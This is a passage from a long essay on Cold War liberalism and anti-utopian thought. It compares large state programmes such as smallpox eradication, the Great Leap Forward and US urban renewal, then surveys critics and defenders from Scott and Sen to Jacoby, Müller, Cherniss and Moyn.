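The Soviet delegate Viktor Zhdanov proposed in 1958 that all countries work together to eradicate smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) agreed the next year but gave the campaign very little money until 1966, when its members narrowly approved $2.4 million for the following year. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million. The intensified campaign began in January 1967 with the goal of eradicating the disease in ten years, and the last natural case occurred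 in October 1977. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, puts the total cost at about $300 million, two thirds of it paid by the affected countries. The total works out to $150 to $200 for each person who died of smallpox in 1967.

Nobody had overall power in the smallpox campaign. The WHO could not force governments to keep their promises, so its staff persuaded officials and sometimes appealed directly to heads of state. No two national programmes were exactly alike. Nepal's first project had protected only 30% of people in the Kathmandu Valley after two and a half years. In 1971 the country began searching house to house for cases and vaccinating everyone nearby, which worked much better (Nepali Times, *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*). Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication*, criticise official American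 histories for crediting a few visionaries who carried one method from country to country. If they are right, the campaign owed more to local trial and error than to a single plan.

Smallpox eradication was an achievement of the Soviet Union as well as of democracies. The Soviet Union donated more than 1,400 million doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, and the United States more than 190 million, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history. The United States gave the most in money and other help. The WHO's accounts list only $8.8 million from the Soviet Union, but they begin in 1967 and value most vaccine at well below its production cost. At the production costs the chapter gives for industrialised countries, the Soviet doses were worth $42 to $56 million. The Soviet government, which allowed its own citizens no opposition, thus did a great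 deal of good abroad, where it needed other governments' consent.

In the last stage of the smallpox eradication campaign in South Asia, some vaccinators used force. One night in Bihar in 1975, health officials and police broke down a family's door, held people down and vaccinated them. An American who worked in India later admitted having been "awful in my conviction of purity of purpose". The historian Paul Greenough found that official reports understated such coercion. Coercion was uncommon, but it caused resentment that may have made later vaccination campaigns harder. The vaccinators were trying to save lives, and the family had no way to stop them, which is the kind of situation Shklar feared.

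The WHO checked more carefully whether smallpox had gone. Countries would stop vaccinating only if they trusted one another's reports, and some governments had concealed cases. From 1973 the WHO sent independent commissions, which included some of the most sceptical scientists, to countries that believed they were free of the disease. Indonesia told the commissioners that they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone.

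### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a plan to overtake Britain through collective farming and backyard steelmaking. The party moved peasants into communes and banned private cooking. Local officials who feared punishment and hoped for promotion competed to report enormous harvests. According to EBSCO, the government announced a harvest of 375 million tons of grain one year when farmers had produced about 200 million.

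Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that more people died in places that grew more food per person. They trace this to grain quotas that officials based on expected harvests and did not reduce when the harvest failed. In an invented example, planners expect two provinces of equal population to harvest 400 and 240 kilograms of grain per person, and set quotas of 200 and 40 so that everyone keeps 200. Both harvests then fall by a quarter, to 300 and 180, but the quotas stay the same, so people in the more productive province keep only 100 kilograms each while those in the other keep 140. If a person needs 110 to survive, people in the more productive province would starve even though the two provinces together have enough grain for everyone.

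Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths for China's Great Leap Forward famine. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, a 2023 comparison of famines, reports that researchers most often cite about 30 million. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao’s Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* uses 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter argues for at least 45 million. Even the lowest figure makes the famine one of the worst in history.

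In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned Mao in a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who agreed with him. Officials went on taking grain and did not begin to reverse the policy until 1961.

### Urban renewal in the United States

Democracies have also cleared away communities to carry out a plan. The US Housing Act of 1949 set the goal of a decent home for every American family. City agencies used federal money under the Act to buy and demolish "slums", then sold the land to developers. By the time Congress ended this urban renewal programme in 1974, cities had displaced around a million people, a disproportionate number of them Black. The writer James Baldwin called urban renewal "Negro removal". A federal commission reported in 1968 that cities had demolished about 400,000 homes in renewal areas and built fewer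 than 11,000 low-rent public homes there.

Courts, elections and newspapers did not protect most of these neighbourhoods. In 1954 the Supreme Court unanimously let Washington take a sound department store because the area around it was blighted. Residents of condemned districts could vote, at least in the North, but they were a small minority, and their city's other voters expected to gain. Some of those voters probably did, since the economists William Collins and Katharine Shester found in 2013 that cities with more renewal money had somewhat higher incomes and property values by 1980. Their averages don't show what happened to the families who had to leave.

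Urban renewal is strong evidence that elections alone do not prevent a bad plan, but it also suggests that open criticism can limit how bad the plan becomes. Residents organised and critics such as Jane Jacobs published, and nobody went to prison for saying that the programme had failed. Politicians gradually gave up clearing whole districts, though this took far too long.

### Scott's four conditions for disaster

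The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), tried to explain why some plans to improve human life end in catastrophe. He argued that the worst cases of social engineering by states have combined four conditions:

1. The state has simplified society so that officials can count and rearrange it, for example with censuses, land registers and standard crops.
2. Its leaders hold what Scott called a high-modernist ideology, an excessive confidence that science can redesign nature and society.
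3. An authoritarian state is willing to use its full power to carry out the design.
4. Society is too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or colonial rule.

Scott thought a full disaster requires all four conditions. He says administrative simplification is also vital to welfare and freedom, since a government can't pay pensions without a list of pensioners (passage reproduced in Isegoria's *High Modernism*, 2014). Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) therefore reads him as an opponent of authoritarianism, not of science. The economist DeLong's *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) places Scott's book in the tradition of Hayek's critique of central planning.

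The six programmes fit Scott's conditions roughly as follows:

| Programme | Simplified society | High modernism | Authoritarian state | Weak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urban renewal | Yes | Yes | No | In condemned districts |
| Tennessee Valley | Yes | Yes | No | Among tenants |
| Smallpox | Yes | Partly | In some countries | In some villages |
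| Apollo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Warp Speed | Slightly | Partly | No | No |

Of the programmes compared here, the Great Leap Forward was the only one that met all four of James Scott's conditions and the only one that killed millions. Scott originally wrote a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority for *Seeing Like a State* but cut it for length.

*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares Scott's list to explaining a wildfire by dry brush, drought, wind and an arsonist. It argues that authoritarianism causes most of the damage and should have been Scott's target. Urban renewal supports this objection, because American planners had high-modernist ideas and detailed maps but far less power than Mao. Yet most authoritarian governments never cause a famine on this scale, and Mao's own party stayed in power after 1962 without causing another, so authoritarianism seems to need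 the other conditions to do this much harm. Unchecked power is still the best condition to remove, because governments also need lists and scientific confidence for useful work such as vaccination.

### Sen on famine and democracy

The Indian economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and ministers who want to be re-elected have a strong reason to act. During a severe drought in Maharashtra in 1973, the state government hired about five million people for public works so they could buy food despite the failed harvest. In China, no newspaper could report the famine under Mao, and no opposition party could use it against him.

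Critics have found exceptions to Sen's claim. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south, where the army was fighting rebels. Malawi had held several elections by 2002, when hundreds or thousands of people starved after officials had sold the grain reserve. Historians also dispute whether India's Bihar drought of 1966–67 caused a famine. A defender of Sen can call Sudan's democracy dysfunctional, but if the famine is the only reason for saying so, no famine could disprove his claim. A weaker version, that elections and a free press make large famines much rarer, is consistent with these cases. It also explains Sudan fairly well, because the starving people had almost no influence on the government in Khartoum.

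Sen thought democracy was better at preventing famine than less visible suffering. In 1989 he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's death rate in ordinary years was so far above China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years than the whole Chinese famine. China had done far better on basic health care and schooling. Liberals who compare only famines therefore miss most of the deaths, and preventing catastrophe is not enough to make a political system good for the poor.

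### How representative the successes are

The four successful programmes are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such programmes work. To find that out, we would need a list of programmes drawn up before anyone knew the results.

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner report on more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. Only 47.9% kept to their budgets, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg blames both honest optimism and deliberate underestimates by promoters who want approval. Projects that repeat a small unit many times, such as solar farms, do much better than dams or nuclear plants, because builders can learn from each unit.

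These figures are a good reason to distrust promoters' forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about whether projects are worth doing. The smallpox campaign cost its international donors $98 million, twice what the WHO had predicted, and missed its ten-year deadline by almost ten months. It failed two of Flyvbjerg's three tests, yet it was one of the best bargains in the history of public spending. The United States, its largest donor, recovers its whole contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to protect itself against the disease.

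The WHO had earlier tried to eradicate malaria, in a campaign that began in 1955, but it gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. The UN children's fund, UNICEF, was so disappointed that it declined to support another eradication campaign and gave very little to the one against smallpox. Smallpox was a much easier target because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination gave long protection. Even so, the historian Randall Packard judges that the smallpox campaign succeeded only "by the thinnest of margins".

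Selection matters less for the question of whether such programmes lead to tyranny. The malaria campaign failed in its aim, but neither it nor urban renewal ended in terror. Opponents also made predictions about some of these programmes in advance, and checking those predictions is a fairer test than picking successes afterwards. Many American conservatives called the TVA socialism, but ninety years later it still sells electricity and the United States still has private industry. These cases don't test Hayek's broader warning about governments that direct all production, because none of the programmes tried to do that.

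### Whether a limited aim explains the difference

An anti-utopian can reply that none of these successes is a counterexample, because each had a limited aim. NASA set out to reach the Moon, not to create a new kind of human being. Popper would have counted the smallpox campaign as piecemeal engineering on a very large scale, since it attacked one specific evil.

This reply is fair if we can tell which aims are limited before we know the results. It is empty if people call a programme limited because it ended well and utopian because it ended badly. The claim that utopias lead to disaster would then be true by definition, and would not help anyone decide whether to approve the next programme.

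Before judging these programmes, we can define a limited aim as one that concerns one part of life and that outsiders can tell has been achieved. Apollo, smallpox eradication and Warp Speed clearly meet this definition. The TVA doesn't, because its aim touched all forms of human concerns and nobody could say when the work was finished. Yet it brought a net gain and did not lead to terror, so a broad aim is not enough to cause a disaster. An anti-utopian could answer that the TVA never had a complete blueprint for the valley, and that its most utopian part, the town of Norris, failed. Both points are true, but the failure of Norris did not harm most of its residents.

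In a contrasting case, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency in June 1975, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her government had the limited aim of lowering the birth rate, and it set targets for sterilisations. To meet these, officials withheld salaries, ration cards and irrigation water from people who refused. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in a year, many of them under such pressure. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how India's family planning campaign had already made villagers wary of smallpox vaccinators. In March 1977 Gandhi held an election, which she expected to win, and voters removed her from office.

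Limited aims are still safer than broad ones. They give officials fewer reasons to interfere with people's lives, and they make failure easier to see. But the sterilisation campaign shows that officials can do terrible things for a limited aim when nobody can stop them, so the size of the aim can't explain the difference by itself.

### What separated the successes from the disasters

The clearest difference is that people outside the successful programmes could stop those running them. Congress could end Apollo, Roosevelt could dismiss Arthur Morgan as chairman of the TVA, and any government could refuse to work with the WHO. In China, even Peng Dehuai, one of the country's most powerful men, could not get Mao to reconsider the Great Leap Forward.

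It also mattered whether outsiders checked the results. Chinese officials reported their own harvests and risked punishment if the figures were low. The companies in Operation Warp Speed had to show their trial data to a regulator, and countries that claimed to be free of smallpox had to let foreign sceptics in to check.

Neither safeguard did much for the tenants at Norris, the family in Bihar or the residents of condemned city districts. The people able to challenge the programmes that harmed them were mostly others. They needed a right to refuse or to receive compensation, whatever the majority wanted. In 1970 Congress passed a law giving relocation payments to people displaced by federal projects, including tenants. This was 37 years after the TVA began clearing land, and too late for most of the families displaced by urban renewal.

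## The revival of Cold War liberalism and its first critics, 1989–2021

When the communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989, Popper and Berlin seemed to have won their argument. The financier George Soros, who had studied at the London School of Economics while Popper taught there, named his foundations after the open society. In 1991 he founded the Central European University to educate people for such a society.

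Some of the reforms that followed were hard to reconcile with Popper's method. Russia freed most prices in January 1992 and quickly sold off state industries, although Popper told Russian readers that year that a market first needs a working legal system. Male life expectancy fell from about 64 in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, and researchers still dispute how much the reforms contributed. But Poland had freed its prices just as suddenly in 1990 and did much better, so speed can't be the whole explanation. Polish voters removed the reformers in 1993, and the next government slowed the sale of state companies but kept the market economy. In Russia, President Yeltsin had the parliament building shelled in October 1993 to end a dispute with the legislature.

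The Forward's *Whither Utopia* suggests that anti-utopianism lost its polemical force when the Eastern bloc fell. Michael Ignatieff, Berlin's biographer, later raised the same worry in a lecture in Riga. In *Cold War Liberalism*, he borrows a line from the poet Cavafy, in which the barbarians who never arrive "were, those people, a kind of solution". He feared that people who no longer face an enemy may find compromise and due process too boring to defend.

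### Iraq

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several American liberals thought they had found such an enemy again. The writers Paul Berman, George Packer and Peter Beinart modelled their liberalism on that of the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., whose *The Vital Center* (1949) had called for social reform at home and a "fighting faith" against communism. In *Terror and Liberalism* (2003), Berman argued that radical Islamists and Saddam Hussein's Baath Party were heirs of European totalitarianism. All three writers supported the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, as did Ignatieff. They wanted America to work through alliances and stay long enough to rebuild Iraq, which Ignatieff thought would take at least ten years.

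Liberal supporters of the invasion of Iraq argued that Saddam's rule was totalitarian, which was plausible, since his army had killed tens of thousands of Kurds in 1988. But their case also assumed that outsiders could replace his government with something better. Within about a week in May 2003, the occupation authority barred senior Baathists from public jobs and dissolved the Iraqi army. Hundreds of thousands of trained soldiers lost their pay, and Iraqi voters could not dismiss the officials responsible. By contrast, the Americans who occupied Japan in 1945 had kept the emperor and governed through the existing ministries.

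Other liberals drew caution from the same tradition. Michael Walzer argued that humanitarian war is justified only to stop a massacre that is happening or about to happen, and that air patrols were already protecting the Kurds. The writer David Rieff thought it utopian to expect America to create a democracy in a country that had never had one. Schlesinger, then 85, compared President Bush's doctrine of preventive war to Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor.

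The Cold War liberals' writings could not settle the dispute. Ignatieff quotes a 1958 letter in which Berlin accepted "even preventive wars" if an attack was very likely or a regime caused very great suffering, but on other occasions Berlin warned against answering one political faith with another. The main question in Iraq was how a country without traditions of compromise could become liberal. *Fear and freedom* points out that Berlin, Aron and Popper modelled their tolerant society on an idealised Britain and said perhaps too little about this question.

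Inspectors found no stocks of the weapons that Bush had given as a reason for the war, and by 2006 Iraqis were fighting a civil war. Packer, Beinart and Ignatieff all admitted that they had judged badly. Cherniss (2019), in *Isaiah Berlin and Reinhold Niebuhr*, recalls that Barack Obama, who had opposed the invasion and was then running for president, named Reinhold Niebuhr as his favourite political thinker. Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian, had warned Americans in 1952 that confidence in their own innocence could lead them to do harm. But a president needs more than humility to decide when to act. In 2011 Obama joined the air war that helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, and he later called the failure to plan for the aftermath his worst mistake.

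### Jacoby's defence of utopia

The historian Russell Jacoby (2005) accuses the Cold War liberals of a different kind of damage. In *Picture Imperfect*, he argues that Popper, Arendt, Berlin and Talmon made all utopian thought look murderous. He doesn't dispute their criticism of Stalinism, but he objects that people now call any plan for a future society utopian, however vicious, and mentions an exhibition on utopias that showed photographs of both a kibbutz and a Nazi concentration camp. Utopian writers from Ovid onwards imagined peace, ease and plenty, whereas the Nazis promised racial purity and war. He adds that nationalism, ethnic hatred and religion drive most of the world's violence, as in Rwanda and Sri Lanka.

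Jacoby attributes the error partly to the critics' lives. He argues that most of them were drawn to the left when young and lost faith in communism before they faced the full threat of fascism, so they built a theory to explain Marxism and then extended it to the Nazis. Talmon's last volume has only about a dozen pages on Nazism. The explanation fits Popper, who marched with the communists in Vienna in 1919, but not Berlin, who by Jacoby's own account lost any sympathy for communism as a child, when he saw a crowd drag a policeman away.

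Jacoby also argues that practical reforms depend on utopian dreaming. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) described a future Boston without inequality, and its readers formed clubs that campaigned for better sewers and public electricity. The Marquis de Condorcet, who expected the perfection of mankind, helped lead France's first anti-slavery society. He proposed gradual emancipation because he feared that a demand for immediate freedom would fail. These cases show that people with enormous hopes can work in small steps, which Popper never denied, but they don't show that reform needs such hopes. The Black students who sat down at the Greensboro lunch counter in 1960, for example, did not need a picture of the perfect society.

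Jacoby's most striking example is Thomas More. In *Utopia* the islanders may practise any religion, but after the Reformation More turned against such ideas, and as Lord Chancellor he imprisoned booksellers and defended the burning of heretics. Fear of utopians can therefore excuse cruelty too. Berlin would have blamed the cruelty on More's belief that there was one true faith and that the state should enforce it.

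In the end Jacoby concedes a good deal to Popper. He gives up blueprints, which he says often reveal a wish to dominate, and defends writers who longed for a better world but refused to describe it, much as Jewish law forbids images of God. His chief example is the German philosopher Ernst Bloch, author of *The Spirit of Utopia* (1918), who defended Stalin's show trials in 1937. Nobody can impose a plan that hasn't been drawn up, but an undescribed future can justify sacrifices at least as easily as a described one, since nobody can check whether it is getting any closer.

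### An ideal England and an ideal America

Hiruta replies to Jacoby that neither Berlin nor Arendt was simply anti-utopian, since each formed an ideal polity by idealising a real country.

Berlin admired England, where he thought people preferred toleration and untidiness to rigid systems. He freely admitted his bias. In his account, the English were not fanatical enough to stage a Bolshevik revolution, and no recent invasion had left them with the wounded pride that he thought had inflamed German nationalism. Although he sympathised with the welfare state, he hardly mentions the liberals who had argued for it. He traced British philosophy from Bacon to Bertrand Russell while treating T. H. Green as a follower of the Germans, and he said that Hobhouse had not impressed him deeply.

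Arendt's ideal was the American republic, whose citizens enjoyed settling public business together. She thought the Americans of her own time were neglecting this inheritance by retreating into private life, while officials used public relations methods to sell their policies. Her great fear was a repeat of Weimar Germany, where people had plenty of private freedom but did too little to defend the republic.

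The two ideals led Berlin and Arendt to opposite judgements in the spring of 1968, when students occupied buildings at Columbia University in New York and the police arrested more than 700 people. Berlin, who was due to receive an honorary degree there, joked that he would bring a water pistol and privately called the rebels complacently ignorant. Arendt visited the campus, criticised the university's leaders and saw the students as citizens acting together, though she found their theories timid.

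Hiruta is right that both writers had hopes as well as fears. Like the classical utopias that Shklar described, their ideals offered a standard for judgement but no plan for rebuilding anything. But people who take an existing country as their ideal can easily overlook what it does to others. In the 1950s, while Berlin was praising English decency, British officials in Kenya were holding tens of thousands of people in camps without trial. Berlin also attributed England's calm partly to its having escaped invasion for centuries, which does not help countries that have been invaded. Part of Jacoby's complaint therefore still holds, because Berlin offers readers much less guidance on what to build than on what to protect.

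### Wright's real utopias

In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright tried to describe what kinds of institutions people should build. He asked whether each alternative would be desirable, whether it would work, and whether people could get there from where they are. To answer these questions, he looked at places that had tried something similar. His examples included worker-owned companies in the Basque Country, Wikipedia, and an unconditional basic income, which would pay everyone enough to live on whether or not they worked.

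One of his best cases was the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre. In 1989 a newly elected left-wing government began letting residents decide how to spend much of the city's investment budget. Neighbourhood assemblies ranked their needs, such as paving and sewers, and elected delegates who negotiated the final list with the city. The process meets Popper's main tests because it changed one institution, addressed specific evils that residents could name, and let them see the next year whether the city had built the sewer. Voters could also end it. They removed the governing party in 2004, and its successors kept the assemblies but gave them less weight, until the city suspended the process in 2017.

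Basic income is harder to test. Popper himself wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum income, so he had little reason to object to the aim. Finland tried a version in 2017 and 2018, paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. In the second year they worked about six days more than a comparison group, and reported better wellbeing. But they knew the money would stop after two years, and nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. A permanent national scheme might change wages and working habits in ways that a small trial can't reveal. Popper conceded a similar point about socialism, that it can't be tested in one village.

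Wright hoped that such projects would together lead beyond capitalism to a democratically controlled economy. That hope isn't a remedy for a specific evil, and no single experiment could confirm it, but Popper's rule still permits it as long as each project has to succeed on its own terms. The hope would become dangerous if officials kept a failing project going because they saw it as a necessary step toward socialism.

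### Populists without a blueprint

In January 2017, the month Donald Trump became president, Amazon ran out of copies of Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. In *Raymond Aron and the contested legacy of 'Cold War Liberalism'*, Stewart counts the historian Timothy Snyder and the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller among those who found inspiration in Cold War liberalism for opposing populism.

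Müller had been working out what the tradition consisted of since 2008. He finds three elements in it, which support one another:

1. Human values conflict, and history follows no fixed course.
2. Liberty means freedom from interference, and a constitution should protect it.
3. The state should provide a decent measure of social support.

Because values conflict and the future is open, no ruler can claim to know the answer, which gives people a reason to want constitutional limits. Social support matters because desperate people may give up on those limits. Müller reads Berlin and Popper as social democrats in practice. Moyn instead puts fear at the centre of the tradition and, according to The Nation (2023), thinks it also explains the tradition's revival.

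Müller found in 2008 that Berlin, Aron and Popper wanted cultivated officials to manage conflicts between values, which is in tension with Cold War liberalism's distrust of concentrated power. Officials have no better formula for ranking liberty and equality than other citizens do, and populists win votes by saying that such officials never listen.

In "What Cold War Liberalism Can Teach Us Today" (*The New York Review of Books*, 2018), Müller also observed that populists have no utopian programme and don't claim to know where history is heading. Berlin's attacks on the dream of a perfect future therefore don't apply to them. Populists claim that they alone represent the real people, so their opponents must be traitors. Berlin's pluralism is a good answer to that claim, because a nation whose members hold conflicting values has no single will for a leader to express.

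Hungary under Viktor Orbán shows that a leader can concentrate power without promising a new kind of society. His party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, wrote a new constitution without the opposition's support and redrew the electoral districts. In 2014 it again won two thirds of the seats, with 45% of the vote. Popper's question of how citizens can get rid of bad rulers applies directly to this case.

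Müller warned liberals against copying the Cold War too closely. He argued that centrists were wrong to treat supporters of Bernie Sanders, the American democratic socialist, as equivalent to Trump's, since Sanders never claimed that his opponents did not belong to the people. Schlesinger's "vital center" had included the non-communist left, and Schlesinger wanted democratic control of the economy.

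### Cherniss on character

In *Liberalism in Dark Times* (2021), Joshua Cherniss interprets part of the tradition as more a discipline of character than a theory. He writes about Max Weber, Albert Camus, Aron, Niebuhr and Berlin, and leaves out Popper and Arendt because they didn't defend liberalism mainly in terms of character. His "tempered liberalism" is opposed to ruthlessness, the willingness to pursue a goal by any means. Its virtues include humility, patience and the strength to live with disappointment.

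In *Joshua L. Cherniss on Liberalism and Ethical Commitment in Dark Times*, Cherniss explained his interest in ruthlessness to Kubekas (2022) with a story about the Marxist philosopher György Lukács. In 1919 Lukács was a political commissar in Hungary's Red Army when a battalion fled. He ordered the execution of one man in ten, chosen at random. Only a few died, but he still spoke of the order with pride in old age. Cherniss thinks moral seriousness helped make Lukács ruthless, because he came to see killing for the cause as a sacrifice of his own innocence.

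The story is a good reason to distrust moral intensity. But Lukács sincerely believed he had the right character, and nobody above him was likely to correct him. A tempered character can also be hard to tell from timidity. Jacoby quotes critics on both the left and the right who thought Berlin avoided public stands that might have lost him friends. It remains safer to design a government on Shklar's assumption that some officials will be brutal unless someone stops them.

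Yet the rules depend on people who will follow them. On 2 January 2021 President Trump phoned Georgia's chief election official, Brad Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Trump's losing margin in the state. Raffensperger refused. Georgia had already counted the presidential ballots three times, once by hand, which helped because anyone who doubted him could check the result.

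## Moyn's charge that liberals gave up on emancipation, and the replies, 2022–2026

Samuel Moyn made the fullest case against the Cold War liberals in his Carlyle Lectures at Oxford in early 2022 and the resulting book, *Liberalism Against Itself* (2023). He calls Cold War liberalism a catastrophe for liberalism in the book's first sentence. The political theorist Jacob Levy and the historian Riccardo Bavaj were still reviewing it in 2025. Bavaj traces the label "Cold War liberalism" to a 1962 editorial in *Studies on the Left*, a radical journal in Wisconsin, and notes that the British writer Anthony Arblaster had already called Cold War liberalism a betrayal of true liberalism in 1984. Jacoby had also accused several of the same thinkers of making all utopian thought look murderous in 2005.

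Moyn added an explanation of how the change happened. He argues that the Cold War liberals revised the list of past thinkers whom liberals honour. They removed Rousseau, Marx and G. W. F. Hegel, the German philosopher who saw history as the growth of freedom, and put them on a list of villains that Moyn calls an "anticanon". He gives a chapter each to Shklar, Berlin, Popper, Arendt, the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb and the literary critic Lionel Trilling. He makes five main charges:

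1. They broke with an older liberalism that had promised emancipation.
2. They left the welfare states of their own time without a theory to defend them.
3. They prepared the way for neoliberalism and neoconservatism.
4. They gave up on freedom for colonised peoples, but made an exception for Zionism.
5. They overreacted to the Soviet Union.

Each charge needs its own evidence, and some are much better founded than others.

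### The liberalism that came before

In Moyn's account, nineteenth-century liberals held two beliefs that their successors abandoned. They thought the best life was one of creative self-making, an ideal they took from Romanticism, the movement around 1800 that prized imagination and originality. Philosophers call a politics built on an ideal of the good life "perfectionist". These liberals also saw history as an opportunity for people to become freer, though most did not think progress was guaranteed.

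Moyn has good evidence that postwar liberals rewrote their own past. *Liberalism Lost* (Johnson and Oh, 2023) confirms his observation that "the Enlightenment" became a standard label for eighteenth-century thought only after the war. Bertrand Russell's *History of Western Philosophy* (1945) describes no episode by that name, and the historian Alfred Cobban was still apologising for the term in 1960. So scholars were defining the Enlightenment as a single movement while some of them were blaming it for the Terror and the Gulag.

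The mood of liberal theory changed too. Müller, who is much friendlier to the Cold War liberals, writes in Project Syndicate's *Liberalism's Forever Crisis* that Moyn's portrait may be simplified but "is not a caricature". Hartman's *Liberalism during Its Respectable Era* (2024) sides with Moyn and sees the older confidence reflected in Roosevelt's New Deal, whose Works Progress Administration gave jobs to the unemployed.

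The legal scholar Stephen Holmes wrote the most damaging review, in the London Review of Books in April 2024. He shows that Moyn repeatedly makes a general statement about Cold War liberals and then withdraws it for particular people. Johnson and Oh noticed the same habit. Together they list these exceptions, all of which Moyn himself allows:

| What Cold War liberals did, according to Moyn | Exceptions he allows |
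|---|---|
| Abandoned the Enlightenment | Shklar |
| Blamed Romanticism for totalitarianism | Berlin, Trilling |
| Traced Stalin's rule back to Rousseau | Shklar |
| Adopted Freud as a teacher of self-restraint | Popper |
| Supported Zionism | Arendt, who gave it up |

A composite portrait can survive some exceptions, but Moyn's covers only six thinkers. Arendt refused the name liberal, and Himmelfarb is best known as a neoconservative. Of the other four, two don't fit what he says about Romanticism.

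The date of the break is also uncertain. In *The Anti-Liberal*, David Bell (2024) points out that Moyn, reviewing a history of the 1848 revolutions in the *New Statesman* in 2023, wrote that liberals had deserted their radical allies in 1848 and more or less stayed with the counter-revolution ever since. If so, liberals had largely given up on emancipation a century before Berlin and Popper. Moyn could answer that liberals returned to emancipation in between, and the new liberalism of Green and Hobhouse supports him. But then the Cold War would be one of several swings between hope and caution, which makes his accusation much less dramatic.

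The caution was also older than the Cold War. Charrayre, in *The Liberals' Cold War*, cites a 1936 lecture by the French historian Élie Halévy, who feared that socialism was feeding a new age of tyrannies and strongly influenced Raymond Aron. In *Two Cheers for the Cold War Liberals*, the historian Joseph Stieb (2023) goes back to the American founders. Abigail Adams wrote that all men would be tyrants if they could, and James Madison designed institutions assuming that people would always form quarrelling factions. An essay on the history site Bunk concludes that the Cold War liberals took parts of the liberal tradition to an extreme because they lived in extreme times.

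Moyn admits a gap in his evidence. He told McAteer in 2022 that his argument needed a baseline and a deviation, and that he had studied the deviation without substantiating the baseline. In Boston Review's *What Happened to Liberalism*, he said it was secondary whether emancipation had really been at the core of Enlightenment thought, because people who construct a canon always choose what they want from the past. Matthews (2024), in *Liberalism against itself*, complains that readers never learn which Enlightenment Moyn means. Moyn's answer is fine for someone who wants today's liberals to read more Hegel, but nobody can betray a tradition that a later historian has put together for his own purposes. This leaves the smaller charge that several leading theorists after 1945 hoped for less than Mill or Hobhouse had, and that their histories of liberalism left out much of what earlier liberals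 had hoped for.

### Who defended the welfare state

Moyn emphasises that while Berlin was lecturing on negative liberty, liberal governments were building their largest and most redistributive states yet. He says a reader of *Two Concepts of Liberty* would have no idea this was happening, and that liberal theory caught up only in 1971, with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, when it was too late.

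Popper proposed a guaranteed minimum income in his Brussels lecture of 1947, and Berlin praised the New Deal in 1950. But these passages are short, and neither man developed a theory of what the welfare state was for. The stronger reply from Moyn's critics is that he left out other liberals who did develop one. Holmes names Arthur Schlesinger Jr., John Kenneth Galbraith and the historian Richard Hofstadter.

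Schlesinger and Galbraith were prominent in Americans for Democratic Action, an organisation founded in 1947 by liberals who opposed communism and wanted to extend the New Deal. In 1956 Schlesinger called for a "qualitative liberalism". He thought the New Deal had dealt with the urgent problems of jobs and security, and that liberals should now improve the quality of people's lives through better schools, cities and culture. This goal is close to the ideal of self-development that Moyn thinks liberals gave up.

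Galbraith built a case for active government on the distrust of concentrated power. In *American Capitalism* (1952) he argued that the largest companies were now restrained less by competition than by other large organisations, which he called "countervailing power". A steel company faced a steelworkers' union, for example, and a food manufacturer faced a chain of grocery stores that could refuse to buy. Galbraith thought the government should help people organise against powerful companies when they were too scattered or too poor to do so themselves, as many farmers and workers had been before the New Deal.

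In his bestseller *The Affluent Society*, published the same year as Berlin's lecture, Galbraith described a family driving an air-conditioned car through badly paved streets full of litter. He argued that Americans had plenty of private goods but too few public ones, and should pay more tax to fund things such as schools and parks. In Britain, the sociologist T. H. Marshall had argued in 1949 that citizens have social rights to education and economic security alongside their right to vote.

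Moyn knew about the Americans he left out. He told Steinmetz-Jenkins, in *Is Liberalism a Politics of Fear?*, that he chose his six thinkers to bring out neglected sides of Cold War liberalism and to give women their due. Bavaj compares leaving out founders such as Schlesinger to writing "a history of Lutheranism without Luther". Moyn had a good reason to write about Shklar and Himmelfarb, but he can't conclude from his selection that liberal theory left the welfare state undefended, because he set aside some of the people who defended it.

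Johnson and Oh would start with the people who made policy. They suggest Leon Keyserling, an economist who worked on the labour and social security laws of 1935. He then planned large military budgets for President Truman, suffered under Senator McCarthy's investigations, and later advised the civil rights movement. He saw no conflict between fighting communism and spending more on the poor.

In *An Interview with Samuel Moyn* (2023), Moyn gave the journalist Samuel McIlhagga another explanation for the welfare state's weakness. He said Western governments built welfare states partly because they feared workers would turn to communism, so support declined when the fear did. The Bulwark's *Liberalism in Defense of Freedom*, a hostile review, also credits fear of communism with helping reform, and quotes President Kennedy's remark in 1963 that when America sends soldiers to Vietnam or West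 Berlin, it doesn't ask for whites only. But the dates don't fit Moyn's account of the decline very well. Social spending grew quickly in the early 1970s, when relations with Moscow were improving. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan began their attack on the welfare state around 1980, when fear of the Soviet Union was rising again.

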